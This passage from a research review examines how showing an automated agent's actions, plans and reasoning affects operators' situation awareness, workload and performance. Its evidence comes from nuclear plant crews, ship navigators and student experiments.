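In the first two experiments, individual parts of the plant were managed by automation such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks (which block unsafe actions). The crews ran the plant themselves and responded when something went wrong. In the third experiment, an agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. The crew monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Without the extra displays, they had to work out what the agent had done from the plant's readings.

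*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe and colleagues' literature review, gives more detail on the displays and results.

| | First two experiments | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What was automated | Individual components | Plant-wide procedures |
| Where the added information appeared | Next to the components, on dedicated displays and in spoken messages | On two additional displays |
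| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Responding to problems | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Completing the task's goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |

The second experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of giving a reason. Crews reported better situation awareness when spoken messages told them what equipment had failed and why than when messages told them only what had failed or when there were no messages. In the first experiment, which gave no reasons for failures, awareness did not improve. Participants in both experiments rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, which according to the review may measure confidence more than awareness.

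In the third experiment, crews noticed fewer deviations and verified less information with the extra displays, though they achieved their goals equally well with and without them. The loss still matters because the operator is there for the occasions when the agent isn't doing its job, even if a missed deviation may do no harm the rest of the time. The students in Loft and colleagues' experiment also verified less with more transparency, but nothing suggests that they became worse at spotting mistakes.

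Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from components to agents. The warning is reasonable, but the type of automation was only one of the differences. The crew's job also changed from running the plant to watching an agent run it, and the information moved away from the equipment it concerned. Each of these differences could explain the result.

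The extra displays in the third experiment mostly showed what the agent was doing and what it would do next, which is Level 1 information in the SAT model, so this experiment also isn't a direct test of adding information to reasoning. Operators can therefore do worse with more information even before the display adds projections or confidence.

### Ship navigators and heavy traffic

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret what an autonomous collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The study used four levels of transparency, which drew on the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input parameters.

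According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's dissertation, the team first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information people need to avoid collisions, then developed the display in workshops with five. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) arranged this information in layers that follow the stages of information processing, from what the system perceives to what it plans to do.

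More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. Adding the reasoning is the only step for which van de Merwe and colleagues single out a change in performance. The dissertation's summary of the experiment reports effects on situation awareness and task performance, but the effect on performance seems to be this slower comprehension rather than an improvement.

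Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, except that navigators with more transparency understood the system's reasoning about as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. We would expect a long explanation to become a burden in complex traffic, so this counts against the idea that busy operators always need less explanation. It isn't very surprising, though, that people who can see the reasoning can answer questions about it.

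The slowdown matters more at sea than it might in a laboratory, because an operator who needs longer to understand a manoeuvre has less time to change it. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care with transparency in time-critical applications. The navigators' understanding also improved, so there seems to be a trade-off between understanding and speed that depends on how far away the other ship is.

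The navigators' task was to interpret the system, not to accept or reject a manoeuvre, so the experiment doesn't show how their own decisions would have changed. It also tests the effect of showing reasoning, not of showing more than reasoning. Planned actions show what the ship will do but don't forecast whether it will pass safely, and none of the four kinds of information states how sure the system is.

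### Expertise and layout

Expertise can't explain why transparency helped in two of the nuclear experiments and not in the third, because the crews in all three were licensed. The third experiment therefore doesn't show that experts need less information than students. The navigators were also all professionals. Together, these experiments show that transparency can help professionals or leave them worse off. To show that expertise changes the effect, researchers would have to give the same displays to professionals and novices.

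Experts may gain less because they can already tell what an agent is doing from the state of the plant or the course of the ship, or they may gain more because they know which of the agent's figures to doubt. The first two nuclear experiments are evidence against the simple version of the first prediction, since the crews knew the plant well and still improved.

People may need practice before they can use extra information, but the evidence is weak. In the second experiment on adaptable transparency, students in the last block of their session were better at telling good advice from bad with the fixed high display than with the fixed low one, by 0.6 standard deviations. In the first block there was no significant difference. Each comparison involved only about 30 students per display, and the first-block result doesn't rule out an equally large advantage. The researchers attributed the change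 between blocks to general improvement with practice, whichever display people used.

Operators differ in attention control as well as experience. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* found a benefit only for people with high attention control, and suggests that this difference may matter for selecting and training operators. A professional could have either high or low attention control, so this trait is separate from expertise.

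The case that layout matters is somewhat stronger, though no experiment here varied it alone. In the third nuclear experiment, operators had to look away from the plant to see the agent's displays. In the first two, much of the information appeared next to the equipment it described, so operators could read it without looking away. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues therefore recommends that designers consider building transparency into existing displays. However, the first two experiments also included some dedicated displays, and performance still improved. A separate screen may do no harm as long as the main one also shows what the automation is doing. An experiment could test the effect of layout by keeping the agent and its procedures the same, and showing its activities on separate screens to some crews and beside the relevant equipment to others.

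The format of the information might matter as much as its position. In their 2025 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues tested students with and without recommendations. Averaged over both conditions, students made correct decisions faster when they saw the system's final scores with a breakdown (15.7 seconds) than when they saw the scores alone (19.9 seconds). With no added information, correct decisions took 14.2 seconds. Students also reported a lower workload with the breakdown than with the scores alone. When they had recommendations, the breakdown did not significantly improve their choices, but the interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 0.1 standard deviations to a gain of 0.7, so a useful benefit remains possible.

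Gegoff and colleagues credit the time saved to their simple graphical symbols, which they contrast with the text and complicated graphics in earlier experiments. This could explain why people slowed down with the full IMPACT display. But the symbols also gave different information from those earlier displays. Students who saw any scores had to say on every mission whether the system's information was accurate. With only the final scores, they had to redo the calculation to find out, while the breakdown let them compare each step with the map. The same breakdown written in words might have saved them nearly as much time.
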